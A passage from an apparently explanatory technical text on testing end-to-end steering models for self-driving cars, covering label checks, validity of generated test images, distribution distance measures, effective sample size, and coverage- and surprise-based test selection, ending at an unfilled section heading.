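The car's own motion provides a check on the scale. *Enhancing Steering Estimation with Semantic-Aware GNNs* (2025) uses it to calculate steering labels for KITTI, a set of real driving recordings. The calculation needs the wheelbase L, the speed v and the yaw rate ψ̇, which is how fast the car's heading changes:

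$$\theta = \tan^{-1}\!\left(\frac{L\,\dot\psi}{v}\right)$$

If a recording has steering labels, the tester can also calculate θ and plot the labels against it. At 15 m/s and a yaw rate of 0.3 radians per second, θ is 0.054 radians. If the logged angle is 0.86 radians, the log records the angle of the steering wheel, and the steering ratio is about 16. If the plotted line misses the origin, the steering sensor does not read zero on a straight road.

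Measuring the ratio is safer than looking it up. NVIDIA gives 16 as a rule of thumb for some manufacturers and warns that the true relation is not linear. In the forum post *dwEgomotion_addOdometry steering angle value*, Pedro quotes an NVIDIA sample program that divides by 14.8. Dividing by 16 when the correct ratio is 14.8 makes every converted angle 7.5 per cent too small.

The steering-wheel angle needed for a bend also depends on speed, because tyres slip slightly. *Real-to-Virtual Domain Unification for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2018) converts curvature, 1/r, to a steering-wheel angle by multiplying it by the wheelbase, the steering ratio and the factor 1 + Kv², where K is a slip coefficient and v is speed. With an assumed K of 0.001, the factor is 1.1 at 10 m/s and 1.9 at 30 m/s. A model trained on motorways may therefore have learned larger steering-wheel angles for the same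 curvature than a test in town requires.

The camera and the steering sensor usually record at different moments. *DataS^3* handles this by interpolating between steering readings to get a value at each image's time stamp. This works only if the two clocks agree. If a driver entering a bend turns the steering wheel at 40° per second, a lag of 0.2 seconds makes the label wrong by 8°. The error disappears on straight road and in the steady part of the bend, so an affected model seems to have trouble only with entering and leaving bends. To find the lag, the tester can estimate the car's rotation from the sideways movement of the images, then shift the steering log until its curve lines up with the rotation curve.

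Filters also have to match. *DataS^3* leaves out frames recorded below 1 m/s. *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks* (2018) leaves out frames below 15 m/s from recordings by the company comma.ai, to discard erroneous steering readings. Since 15 m/s is 54 km/h, the same filter would remove every frame recorded at a legal speed from a suite for a city with a 50 km/h limit.

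### How swapped cameras can look like poor generalisation

Bojarski and colleagues recorded with two cars, a Lincoln and a Ford, and placed the cameras in similar positions in both. A difference in camera position can cause steering errors, as the swapped left and centre cameras in Udacity's training data show. Suppose the left camera sits half a metre from the centre one, and the model has learned, like DAVE-2, to return to its proper position within two seconds. At 15 m/s the car covers 30 metres in those two seconds. An arc that moves it half a metre sideways over that distance has a radius of 900 metres, which requires about 2.8° at the steering wheel with the wheelbase and steering ratio used above. The model would then be wrong by about 2.8° on every straight frame, even though it is responding correctly to the view it receives.

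The average signed error is more informative than the mean absolute error, because the swap pushes every error to the right, while errors from unfamiliar scenery are more likely to fall on both sides. A tester who looked only at the mean absolute error could easily conclude that the model fails in the new environment.

A tester can find the fault from the images without running a model. If the three cameras point the same way, a nearby lamp post appears furthest to the right in the left camera's image and furthest to the left in the right camera's. In Udacity's swapped set, the post would be furthest to the right in the images labelled "centre".

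### Checking altered and generated images

An altered image must still show a road that a person could drive on, and the original steering angle must still be correct for it. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a *valid* input as one that a person who knows the field can confidently label. An image can be valid without being realistic. A heavily edited photograph of a dog may look artificial, but people can still see that it shows an animal.

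Early tools for generating tests did not check validity. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined the tests that three of these tools (DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic) generated for eight networks that read handwritten digits or photographed house numbers. To check the tests, the researchers trained a *variational autoencoder* on the same images as the networks. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. It does this well for images like those it was trained on and badly for most others, so a test can be rejected as invalid if its reconstruction quality falls below a threshold.

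Dola and colleagues set the threshold using pictures of clothing, animals and vehicles as examples of invalid inputs. The check wrongly rejected 0.3 per cent of genuine handwritten digits and 2.4 per cent of genuine house numbers. It wrongly accepted 1.4 per cent of the clothing pictures and 6.2 per cent of the animal and vehicle pictures.

On average, the check classified 42 per cent of the generated tests as invalid, including every test from DeepConcolic. Invalid tests reached at least as much coverage of the networks' neurons as valid ones in 72 per cent of comparisons, so a tester who aims for high coverage may collect invalid tests. Dola and colleagues then added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's search. This raised the number of valid tests by a factor of 5.6 for handwritten digits and 1.6 for house numbers.

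The 42 per cent figure depends heavily on the checking model. The autoencoder rejected 36 to 46 per cent of DLFuzz's tests for three of the handwriting networks and under 1 per cent for the fourth. When Dola and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with another generative model, PixelCNN++, the new model rejected all of the tests.

Riccio and Tonella later compared this check and a similar one with the judgements of 220 people. The automated checks matched people's judgements 78 per cent of the time overall, but the rate varied greatly between tools. For DeepXplore's handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues' check rejected 65 of the 75 images that people could read and accepted all 18 that people could not read. Many of the tests in the original 42 per cent were therefore probably usable.

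Riccio and Tonella also found that a valid image can have the wrong label. Among the valid house-number tests, on average only 38 per cent still showed the original digit. The equivalent in driving is a convincing image of a road that now bends the other way but keeps its original label.

A more basic drawback is that an autoencoder trained only on sunny suburbs will reconstruct a city street at dusk badly, so the check will reject the environment the tester wants to study. Similarly, when a tool called DeepJanus drew house numbers in black and white, people judged 61 per cent of the images valid, but Dola and colleagues' check accepted none. For driving, reconstruction quality is more useful for measuring distance from the training data than for filtering images.

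Newer checks compare each altered image with its original instead. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 measures of similarity, some based on pixels and some on features such as the outlines of objects. A classifier uses these measures to accept or reject each image. When its confidence is too low, a person judges the image and the classifier learns from the answer. Accuracy averaged 97 per cent on a public image set and on photographs of power-grid equipment to which a company had added fog, rain or snow. One rejected image had so much snow that even an expert could not have inspected the equipment. The method needs an original image, so it cannot check a scene built from scratch in a simulator.

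In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) generate new images from captions and keep those in which an object detector still finds the labelled object. That may be enough to check the label "dragonfly", but detecting a road does not establish which way to steer. The road-shape check that Baresi and colleagues built for driving images is closer to what a steering suite needs. Its similarity scores correlated at 0.63 with people's judgements of whether two images showed the same road. Those judgements are also coarse, since people can see that a road still bends left but not that the correct steering angle has changed from 3° to 5°.

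Simulated copies of real drives avoid much of this problem. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) pairs real KITTI images with synthetic versions from Virtual KITTI 2, which follow the original camera path frame by frame. Both images in a pair share a viewpoint, so the original steering angle should also apply to the copy, and the tester can compare a steering model's outputs on the two.

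Manual inspection is still common practice, according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). The inspected sample has to be large enough to support the result the tester wants to report. If a person inspects 100 randomly chosen images and finds none invalid, up to about 3 per cent of the suite could still be invalid, at 95 per cent confidence. If a model fails on 5 per cent of the suite, invalid images could then account for more than half of its failures.

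### Comparing the steering angles

Once the labels are sound, the tester can measure how far the suite differs from the training data. The simplest comparison uses the steering angles alone. The tester sorts both sets of labels into the same bins and computes the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the two lists of shares. With training shares p, suite shares q and midpoints m = (p + q)/2, the formula is

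$$\text{JSD} = \frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The result is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they share no bins. Comparing each list with the midpoint, instead of with the other list, avoids dividing by zero when one list has an empty bin.

Suppose 10 per cent of the training frames show left turns, 80 per cent straight road and 10 per cent right turns, while the suite has 40, 20 and 40 per cent:

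| | p | q | m | p log₂(p/m) | q log₂(q/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.132 | 0.271 |
| Straight | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.542 | −0.264 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.132 | 0.271 |
| Sum | | | | 0.278 | 0.278 |

The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.278. Byun and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a score they call *semantic balance*, which they use to compare suites chosen by different rules. Here the score is 0.722. Their reference mix is the training data. A tester building a shifted suite may intend a low balance against the training data, and so also needs the score against the mix expected in the new environment.

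Software can give different numbers for the same data. With natural logarithms, the divergence in the example is 0.193. The function in SciPy, a common Python library, also uses natural logarithms by default, but it returns the square root of the divergence, 0.439.

The choice of bins matters even more. Suppose that all the turns in the training data are gentle and all those in the suite are sharp. Splitting each turn bin into gentle and sharp raises the divergence from 0.278 to 0.639 for the same frames. Very narrow bins overstate the divergence, because the share of frames in each bin differs by chance alone. A useful baseline is the divergence between two halves of the training drives, calculated with the same bins.

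### Training a classifier to separate the datasets

Steering angles contain no information about light or scenery, so a suite recorded at midnight could have a balance of 1 against daytime training data. To compare the images themselves, the tester can train a classifier to predict whether a frame comes from the training data or the suite. It should learn from equal numbers of frames from each and then classify frames from drives it has not seen. An accuracy near 50 per cent means this classifier found no usable difference, though a better one might.

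In the steering example, a classifier given only the steering bin would do best by assigning turns to the suite and straight frames to the training data. It would classify 80 per cent of the frames from each source correctly. In general, the highest possible accuracy is (1 + D)/2, where the distance D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Here D is 0.6.

An image classifier can tell the suite from the training data by a dirty lens, a visible bonnet or a different compression setting, even if the driving environment is the same. The tester should therefore train the same kind of classifier to separate two groups of training drives. If it reaches 95 per cent there too, a score of 95 per cent on the new suite is no evidence of a new environment. The tester can also cover parts of the images. If accuracy falls sharply when the bottom edge is hidden, the classifier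 was probably using the bonnet.

### Why distance does not measure difficulty

A large distance only means that the frames are different, and the difference may not matter for steering. A classifier could separate blue skies from grey ones almost perfectly, while a good steering model ignores the sky. Conversely, worn lane markings may change only a few pixels and still cause the model to leave its lane. Some shifts even make driving easier, such as the example's suite of only straight road, which has a divergence of 0.108 from the training mix.

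Baresi and colleagues reported both distance from the training data and failures for the same driving conditions. They measured distance as the average reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the driving models' own training images. Instruction-edited images of the conditions closest to the training data had a distance of 0.074. Inpainted images of the furthest conditions had nearly the same distance, 0.078, but caused about 1.7 times as many failures. Refined images of the furthest conditions were slightly more distant, at 0.082, yet caused fewer failures than the inpainted ones. The furthest instruction-edited images had a much larger distance, 0.218, and caused by far the most failures. Distance may therefore help to separate mild changes from extreme ones, but it is too crude to rank similar suites.

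Distance is also an unreliable guide to validity. *TestifAI* (2026) measured altered images with the Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the features a trained network extracts from two sets of images. In one of its image sets, some images were recognisable and others at the same distance were not.

The only way to find out how difficult a suite is for a model is to run the model on it. The difficulty may differ between models, as it did for Byun and colleagues' three steering networks.

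### How many independent tests a suite contains

Frames from the same drive share the weather, the light, the driver and much of the road, so the model's errors on them are correlated. The average error over 55,262 such frames, the number in Byun and colleagues' master suite, is therefore a less precise estimate than an average over 55,262 independent frames. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent frames that would give an equally precise average.

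Suppose the suite has k drives of m frames each. The error on each frame has variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between the errors on two frames from the same drive. The sum of the errors in one drive has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of that drive's average:

$$\text{Var}(\text{drive average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

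If the drives are independent of one another, averaging over k of them divides this by k. With independent frames, the variance would be σ²/(km). The term in square brackets is therefore the factor by which correlation increases the variance, which statisticians call the *design effect*. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the 55,262 frames come from 10 equal drives, each drive has about 5,526 frames. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 5,525 × 0.05, or about 277, and the effective sample size is 55,262/277, or about 199.

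Suppose the model fails on 10 per cent of the frames. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate is about 9.7 to 10.3 per cent assuming the frames are independent, but about 5.8 to 14.2 per cent with an effective sample size of 199 frames.

Saving more frames from the same drives hardly helps. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, which is 200 here, so doubling the frame rate would add less than one effective frame. Spreading the same 55,262 frames over 20 drives would raise the effective sample size to about 397. The Udacity training set described in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* has 101,397 frames but only five driving videos. With the same correlation, its effective sample size would be at most 100.

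A small amount of variation between drives is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. If the drives' underlying average errors have a standard deviation of 0.5° and the errors of frames within a drive have one of 2.2°, then ρ is 0.25/(0.25 + 4.84), or about 0.05. The tester should estimate both standard deviations from the suite, since the correlation depends on the model and the measure of error as well as the roads.

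### Resampling whole drives

The *bootstrap*, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can give a confidence interval without a separate estimate of ρ. For driving data, the tester has to draw whole drives instead of single frames, so that correlated frames stay together. Take ten invented drives of equal length with these mean absolute errors, in degrees:

1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.8, 3.3

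The ten drives have an average error of 2.0°. The tester draws ten drives at random, putting each one back before the next draw. One sample might contain the drives with errors of 1.5°, 2.4° and 3.3° twice each and leave out those with 1.4°, 1.6° and 2.8°. Its average is 2.14°. After 10,000 repetitions, the tester sorts the averages and discards the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent. The remaining averages range from about 1.6° to 2.4°. If the drives differ in length, each repetition should average the errors over all the drawn frames, so that each drive counts in proportion to its length.

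With only ten drives, this interval tends to be too narrow. The standard t-interval, computed from the ten drive averages, is about 1.5° to 2.5°. With two drives, such as those Udacity recorded along El Camino Real, resampling is almost useless because it can produce only three different averages.

To compare two models, the tester should draw the same drives for both and record the difference between their errors each time. A difficult drive usually raises both models' errors, so the interval for the difference is often much narrower than one would expect from the two separate intervals.

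Resampling must also group drives by what they share, such as the evening on which they took place. If all ten took place on one foggy evening, they are a single example of fog, and resampling them cannot estimate how the error would vary on other foggy evenings.

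## Choosing which inputs to test: coverage, surprise and uncertainty

A few evenings of driving can produce more frames than a team has time to examine. If a person needs 30 seconds to check a frame's label and look into any failure, the 55,262 frames in the master suite that Byun and colleagues used would take about 460 hours. If the model itself was driving, someone also has to supply the correct steering angles. Testers therefore run the model on every frame, which requires no labels, and use a rule to pick the frames that people will examine.

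Many of these rules come from an *adequacy criterion*, a score for how thoroughly a suite exercises a model or its range of inputs. Most criteria define a list of targets, and *coverage* is the share of targets that the suite reaches. In 2021 experiments, Byun and colleagues turned each criterion into a selection rule with a greedy procedure. They went through the pool in random order, kept a frame only if it reached a new target, and stopped after 10,000 frames. They used the same order for every criterion, since a different order would have led to a different selection.

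The greedy procedure keeps at most one frame per target, so it stops early when a criterion has few targets. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) tested a version of DAVE-2 with 1,560 neurons. If each neuron is one target, the procedure selects at most 1,560 frames, however large the budget.

### Counting neurons and sections

A neuron's *activation* is the number it outputs for a given frame. *Neuron coverage*, introduced with the testing tool DeepXplore in 2017, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test. With a low threshold, a few frames can cover most of the network. Byun and colleagues point out that some networks use the sigmoid activation function, whose output is always above zero. With a threshold of zero, a single frame covers every neuron that uses it. The same tests can therefore produce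 very different coverage on two models that steer equally well.

*K-multisection coverage* is finer. The tester runs the training data through the network, notes each neuron's lowest and highest activation, and divides that range into k equal sections. Coverage is the share of sections, across all neurons, that the tests reach. Measuring it on a large network takes a lot of memory. Byun and colleagues calculate that 100 million neurons with 100 sections each make ten billion targets, and that recording which ones a single test reaches takes 1.25 gigabytes. They used 3, 10 and 20 sections per neuron, and for their two larger networks they counted only the last few layers.

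*Neuron boundary coverage* uses the same training ranges but counts only activations outside them. Each neuron has two targets, an activation below the training minimum and one above the training maximum. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper target.

### One neuron and five tests

Suppose a neuron's activations on the training data range from 0 to 1, and this range is divided into five sections. Three test frames produce activations of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.3. The first falls in the lowest section and the second in the middle one, so multisection coverage is 2/5. The third exceeds the training maximum, so boundary coverage is 1/2.

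The table adds the three frames one at a time, followed by two more extreme ones. For neuron coverage, the threshold is 0.75.

| Activation of the added frame | Neuron coverage | Multisection coverage | Boundary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0/1 | 1/5 | 0/2 |
| 0.5 | 0/1 | 2/5 | 0/2 |
| 1.3 | 1/1 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| 1.8 | 1/1 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| −0.2 | 1/1 | 2/5 | 2/2 |

Data outside the training range raise boundary coverage but not multisection coverage, because all the multisection targets lie inside the range. From these five frames, greedy selection by multisection coverage would keep the frames with activations 0.1 and 0.5, while boundary coverage would lead it to keep those with 1.3 and −0.2. Neither criterion measures how far outside the range an activation lies, so 1.8 adds no coverage after 1.3.

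In a real network, an unfamiliar frame pushes only some neurons outside their ranges. Others may stay within their ranges but reach new sections of them, so multisection coverage can rise as well, though usually by less. Kim and colleagues measured both kinds of coverage on DAVE-2 with 5,614 ordinary test images, then added 700 images in which a black rectangle hid part of the view. Boundary coverage rose from 0.51 to 5.29 per cent, and multisection coverage from 33.53 to 35.15 per cent.

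Each of the 1,560 neurons has two boundaries, so those percentages correspond to 16 boundaries before and 165 after. Strong neuron activation coverage rose from 1.03 to 10.58 per cent, or from 16 to 165 neurons. The tests therefore reached only upper boundaries, probably because many networks replace negative activations with zero. If a neuron's training minimum is already zero, no test can go below it, so boundary coverage could never exceed 50 per cent in a network made up entirely of such neurons.

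*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) reports a sharper contrast in an image classifier. Beyond what the training data had covered, 10,000 ordinary test images added 8.52 percentage points of multisection coverage and no boundary coverage. Adversarial images, altered to cause wrong answers, added no multisection coverage and 13.83 points of boundary coverage. But 1,000 images with adversarial alterations that didn't change the model's answers also added 3.33 points of boundary coverage. Boundary coverage therefore increases with unfamiliar activations, whether or not the model fails.

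Distribution shift may also leave activations within range. At dusk, a neuron that responds to bright lane markings may have a low activation. In the example, an activation of 0.1 could come from a sunny frame without markings or a dark frame with them, and no criterion based on this neuron alone could distinguish the two.

### Measuring surprise

Criteria that treat each neuron separately also miss unusual combinations of activations. If two neurons are always both high or both low on the training data, a test frame that makes one high and the other low is unusual, even though each neuron stays within its training range. *Surprise* considers several neurons together. Kim and colleagues record the activations of a chosen set of neurons, usually one layer, as an *activation trace*, then measure how unusual a new frame's trace is compared with the training traces.

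*Likelihood-based surprise* starts by estimating how densely the training traces fill the space around the new one. The method, kernel density estimation, puts a small bell curve K on each of the N training traces and averages their heights at the new trace. With a(x) for the trace of frame x, the density and the surprise are

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K\big(a(x)-a(x_i)\big)\qquad \text{LSA}(x)=-\ln\hat f(x)$$

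The lower the density, the higher the surprise. Suppose the neuron from the example had activations of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 on five training frames, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.1. The three test frames then have these values:

| Activation | Within the training range | Density | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | 2.564 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.0094 | 4.7 |
| 1.3 | No | 0.0089 | 4.7 |

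The activations 0.5 and 1.3 are almost equally surprising, because each is 0.3 away from the nearest training activation. Boundary coverage counts only 1.3, which is outside the training range. Surprise can therefore also identify frames whose activations fall in a gap within that range.

*Distance-based surprise* needs classes. Take a classifier that assigns a new photograph to the class "stop sign". The tester finds the closest training trace that the model also classifies as a stop sign, and measures the distance to it, dist_a. From that training trace, the tester measures the distance to the closest trace of any other class, dist_b. The surprise is the ratio:

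$$\text{DSA}(x)=\frac{\text{dist}_a}{\text{dist}_b}$$

If dist_b is 6, a photograph at a distance of 3 has a surprise of 0.5, and one at a distance of 9 has a surprise of 1.5. Steering angles have no class boundary from which to compute dist_b, so Kim and colleagues used only the likelihood-based version for steering models. Sorting the angles into left, straight and right would create artificial classes. With a cut at 5°, two almost identical frames at 4.9° and 5.1° would belong to different classes. The distance between them would be close to zero, and dividing by it would give ordinary frames nearby extremely high surprise scores.

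Testers can choose the most surprising frames or spread their choice over the whole range of surprise. To measure *surprise coverage*, they divide the range from 0 to an upper limit U into n equal buckets and calculate the share that contain at least one frame from the suite. With U = 5 and ten buckets, the surprise values of the activations 0.5 and 1.3 fall in the same bucket, so a greedy selection keeps only one of them. The activation 0.1 has negative surprise and falls in no bucket, so coverage is 1/10. Each frame falls in at most one bucket, so testers need at least as many buckets as frames in their budget. Byun and colleagues, who used the distance-based version, set the number of buckets to two or three times their budget.

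Kim and colleagues prefer test inputs with a range of surprise values because extremely surprising inputs may be irrelevant. The more surprising of the images they altered for the steering model Chauffeur tended to be harder for people to recognise. A tester who always picks the most surprising frames may therefore collect invalid ones.

The settings also affect the result. Kim and colleagues chose the upper limit by hand, 150 for DAVE-2 and 5 for Chauffeur. The choice of layer can matter even more. On a classifier of handwritten digits, they used likelihood-based surprise to separate ordinary images from one kind of adversarial image. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The method scored 99.48 per cent with the first layer's activations and 37.96 per cent with the last hidden layer's.

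### Dividing the images into cells

Retraining a model changes its activations, so neuron coverage and surprise have to be recalculated for every new version. Byun and colleagues defined *manifold combination coverage*, which depends only on the images. It sorts them by a few learned features and counts the combinations of those features in the test suite.

The features are the numbers into which a *variational autoencoder* compresses an image. Its compressing half, the encoder, gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number. During training, the software draws a random value from each of these normal distributions, and the other half, the decoder, reconstructs the image from the drawn values. If x is an image and z its list of numbers, training maximises

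$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\text{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q moves away from a standard normal distribution. The decoder receives slightly different values each time, so nearby lists have to produce similar images.

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) illustrates the result with pictures of simple shapes. Its autoencoder described each picture with six numbers. Five of them controlled the shape's horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and outline, and the sixth had no visible effect. With road images, a number might track the brightness or the direction of a bend, but training doesn't guarantee that any number will have such a clear meaning.

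Byun and colleagues compressed each driving image into seven numbers and divided each number's range into five bins. Each bin held a fifth of the training images, so the bins were narrow where training images were common and wide where they were rare. An image's cell is its combination of seven bins, such as 2-5-1-3-3-4-1. There are 5⁷, or 78,125, cells, and each image falls into exactly one, so 10,000 tests can cover at most 12.8 per cent of them. The team also tried six bins, which gives 279,936 cells and lowers the maximum to 3.6 per cent. A low percentage therefore does not indicate a poor test suite, and percentages from different settings are not comparable.

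The 27,046 training images can occupy at most 34.6 per cent of the 78,125 cells, so at least 65.4 per cent of the cells are combinations that the training data never contained. Some of these may not correspond to any possible road scene. Even if the images are spread equally across the bins, they may be spread unequally across the cells, because the seven numbers can be correlated.

Greedy selection takes one image from each occupied cell. If 1,000 images of much the same straight road fall in one cell, it keeps one of them, and it also keeps the only image in a rare cell. This removes many near-duplicate video frames, but the selected suite no longer reflects how often each kind of scene appears in the pool.

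Unlike multisection coverage, this criterion can be raised by images outside the training range, because its outermost bins have no outer limit and every image falls in a cell. However, an encoder may put images of two very different streets from an unfamiliar environment in the same cell, and the greedy procedure would then discard one.

Dola and colleagues use a similar criterion but filter out images unlike the training data before counting. The filter stops meaningless images from inflating coverage, but it has the same drawback for a new environment as their earlier validity check. Their method also leaves out numbers that have no effect on the image, which is more useful here. If one of the seven numbers had no effect, only 15,625 cells would represent real differences, and each would be split into five that images fall into by chance.

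The decoder can help a tester decide what to record next. Byun and colleagues show this with handwritten digits, describing each image by two numbers and dividing each number's range into ten bins, which gives 100 cells. A set of 45 images that deliberately left out the digits 2 and 6 reached 34 of the cells. Decoding some of the empty cells produced pictures of the missing digits. For a driving suite, an empty cell might decode to a sharp left bend in shadow.

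The method requires training an autoencoder first. The autoencoders had 13 to 38 million weights, at least 13 times as many as the largest of the three steering models. But the tester trains the autoencoder only once and can reuse the selected inputs for every later version of the steering model.

### Putting uncertain frames first

*Prioritisation* orders the pool so that the tests most likely to fail come first, usually by how uncertain the model is. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and a common measure of its uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities:

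$$H=-\sum_{c} p_c\ln p_c$$

An image with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11. An image with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has an entropy of 1.08, so it comes earlier in the order.

A steering model outputs one angle and no probabilities. Byun and colleagues therefore used *dropout*, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. If the tester leaves it on and runs the same frame several times, the angles differ slightly, and their variance serves as the measure of uncertainty. Here are invented results for two frames:

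| Frame | Angles from five runs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 3.0°, 3.2°, 2.9°, 3.1°, 2.8° | 3.0° | 0.02 |
| Glare on wet road | 1°, 6°, 3°, −2°, 7° | 3.0° | 10.8 |

The mean angle is the same, but a tester with time for only one frame would examine the one with glare. The method requires dropout layers in the network and several runs per frame. It also misses consistent errors, such as those of a model that always outputs zero and so has no variance, even in a sharp bend.

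Byun and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the top 20 per cent of the ranked inputs contained more than 80 per cent of those that caused failures. With video, however, the highest-ranked frames may be nearly identical. If glare lasts three seconds and the camera saves ten frames per second, 30 frames of one event can fill the top of the list. One remedy, which Byun and colleagues also tested, is to run the greedy coverage procedure on the inputs in ranked order instead of random order. The test suite then includes only the most uncertain frame from each cell.

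Testers cannot estimate the failure rate in the new environment from a suite chosen by uncertainty alone, because its inputs are selected for being likely to cause failures. They also need a random sample of whole drives to estimate that rate.

### Which rules work for a steering angle

Only distance-based surprise and entropy need classes. The table also lists what else each rule needs.

| Rule | Needs classes | Uses the model's activations | Uses training data |
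|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | No | Yes | No |
| Multisection coverage | No | Yes | Yes, for the ranges |
| Boundary coverage | No | Yes | Yes, for the ranges |
| Likelihood-based surprise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Distance-based surprise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manifold combination coverage | No | No | Yes, to train the autoencoder |
| Entropy | Yes | No | No |
| Dropout variance | No | No, but needs dropout layers | No |

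Byun and colleagues tested surprise only in its distance-based form, so they had to leave it out of their steering tests. In those tests, manifold coverage did better than the neuron criteria when the researchers did not prioritise inputs, but the results do not show how either compares with surprise.

### Neural Coverage and the dispute about it

Thresholds, sections and buckets all require choices that can change the result. Yuan and colleagues proposed a criterion without such settings, *Neural Coverage*, and presented it at a software engineering conference in 2023. It measures how widely the activations in each layer vary and how strongly they vary together. For a layer with m neurons, let ς_ij be the covariance between the activations of neurons i and j over the test suite. When i and j are the same neuron, this is its variance. The layer's score is

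$$\text{NLC}_{\text{layer}}=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|\varsigma_{ij}|$$

and the network's score is the sum over its layers. The formula needs no classes, so it would also work for a steering model, although none of the nine networks in the paper steers a car.

Yuan and colleagues wanted a score that depends more on a test suite's variety than on its size. They compared 10,000 different images with 100,000 noisy copies of only 100 images. For one classifier, the copies raised multisection coverage by 28.37 percentage points, while the different images raised it by 8.52. Their score, Neural Coverage, increased more for the different images (1.03) than for the copies (0.47). This matters for driving, where thousands of frames may show nearly the same view.

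The objections come from Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped devise the surprise criteria that Yuan and colleagues criticised. Their main objection is that adding tests can lower Neural Coverage. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4, or 62.5, so the larger suite gets a lower score even though it includes both original tests.

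Yuan and colleagues had noticed that the variance can fall, and their method updates the score only when a new test increases it. Kim and colleagues show that this repair makes the score depend on the order of the tests:

| Order of the activations | Score after two tests | Score after four tests |
|---|---|---|
| +10, −10, +5, −5 | 100 | 100 |
| +5, −5, +10, −10 | 25 | 62.5 |

In the upper row, the repair ignores the tests with +5 and −5 because they would lower the variance. In the lower row, those tests come first and stay in the calculation. Multisection and boundary coverage do not have this problem, because a target stays reached once any test has reached it. For these criteria, the order affects which tests a greedy selection keeps, but not the coverage of a fixed suite.

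Kim and colleagues shuffled two image test sets 20 times each and recalculated the score for three networks. Depending on the network, the lowest score was 0.84 to 4.22 per cent below the highest on the smaller images, and 7.46 to 10.42 per cent below on the larger ones. Two teams testing the same model with the same suite could therefore report noticeably different results if they ran the inputs in different orders. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the repaired version also depends on input order in language models.

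Kim and colleagues also point out that Neural Coverage has no maximum, so a tester cannot convert it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. The last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total in every case they examined, although the criterion was meant to reflect all layers. They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the activations fill, but acknowledge that this would not solve the problems of order and falling scores. The determinant would also be zero for any layer containing a neuron with constant output.

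They also dispute the experiment with noisy copies, arguing that whether 100,000 copies of 100 images are less diverse than 10,000 different images depends on how one measures diversity. By a measure based on the network's activations, copies of 100 randomly chosen images differed very little from the full test set. For a driving suite, Yuan and colleagues have the stronger argument, because 100 road scenes with added noise still contain only 100 road layouts, even if the noise produces varied activations.

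Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their paper explains why they introduced the repair but does not address its dependence on order. Kim and colleagues accept that the score could still guide software that generates new tests. To compare two finished suites of equal size, a tester can leave out the repair and calculate the covariances over each whole suite, which gives the same score whatever order the tests are in.

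## How a shifted master suite changed the ranking of criteria

Byun and colleagues compared how well these criteria find failures, which is mainly what a tester choosing between them wants to know. They presented the results in October 2021 at the International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering in Wuhan. Most earlier evaluations had used adversarial images, and a criterion that does well on those may do badly on ordinary ones. The team was also testing its own idea, manifold combination coverage, which Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) had proposed in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* with only preliminary experiments.

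Manifold coverage found fewer failures than random choice on handwritten digits, about as many on photographs of objects, and roughly two to four times as many on steering.

### Three tasks and their master suites

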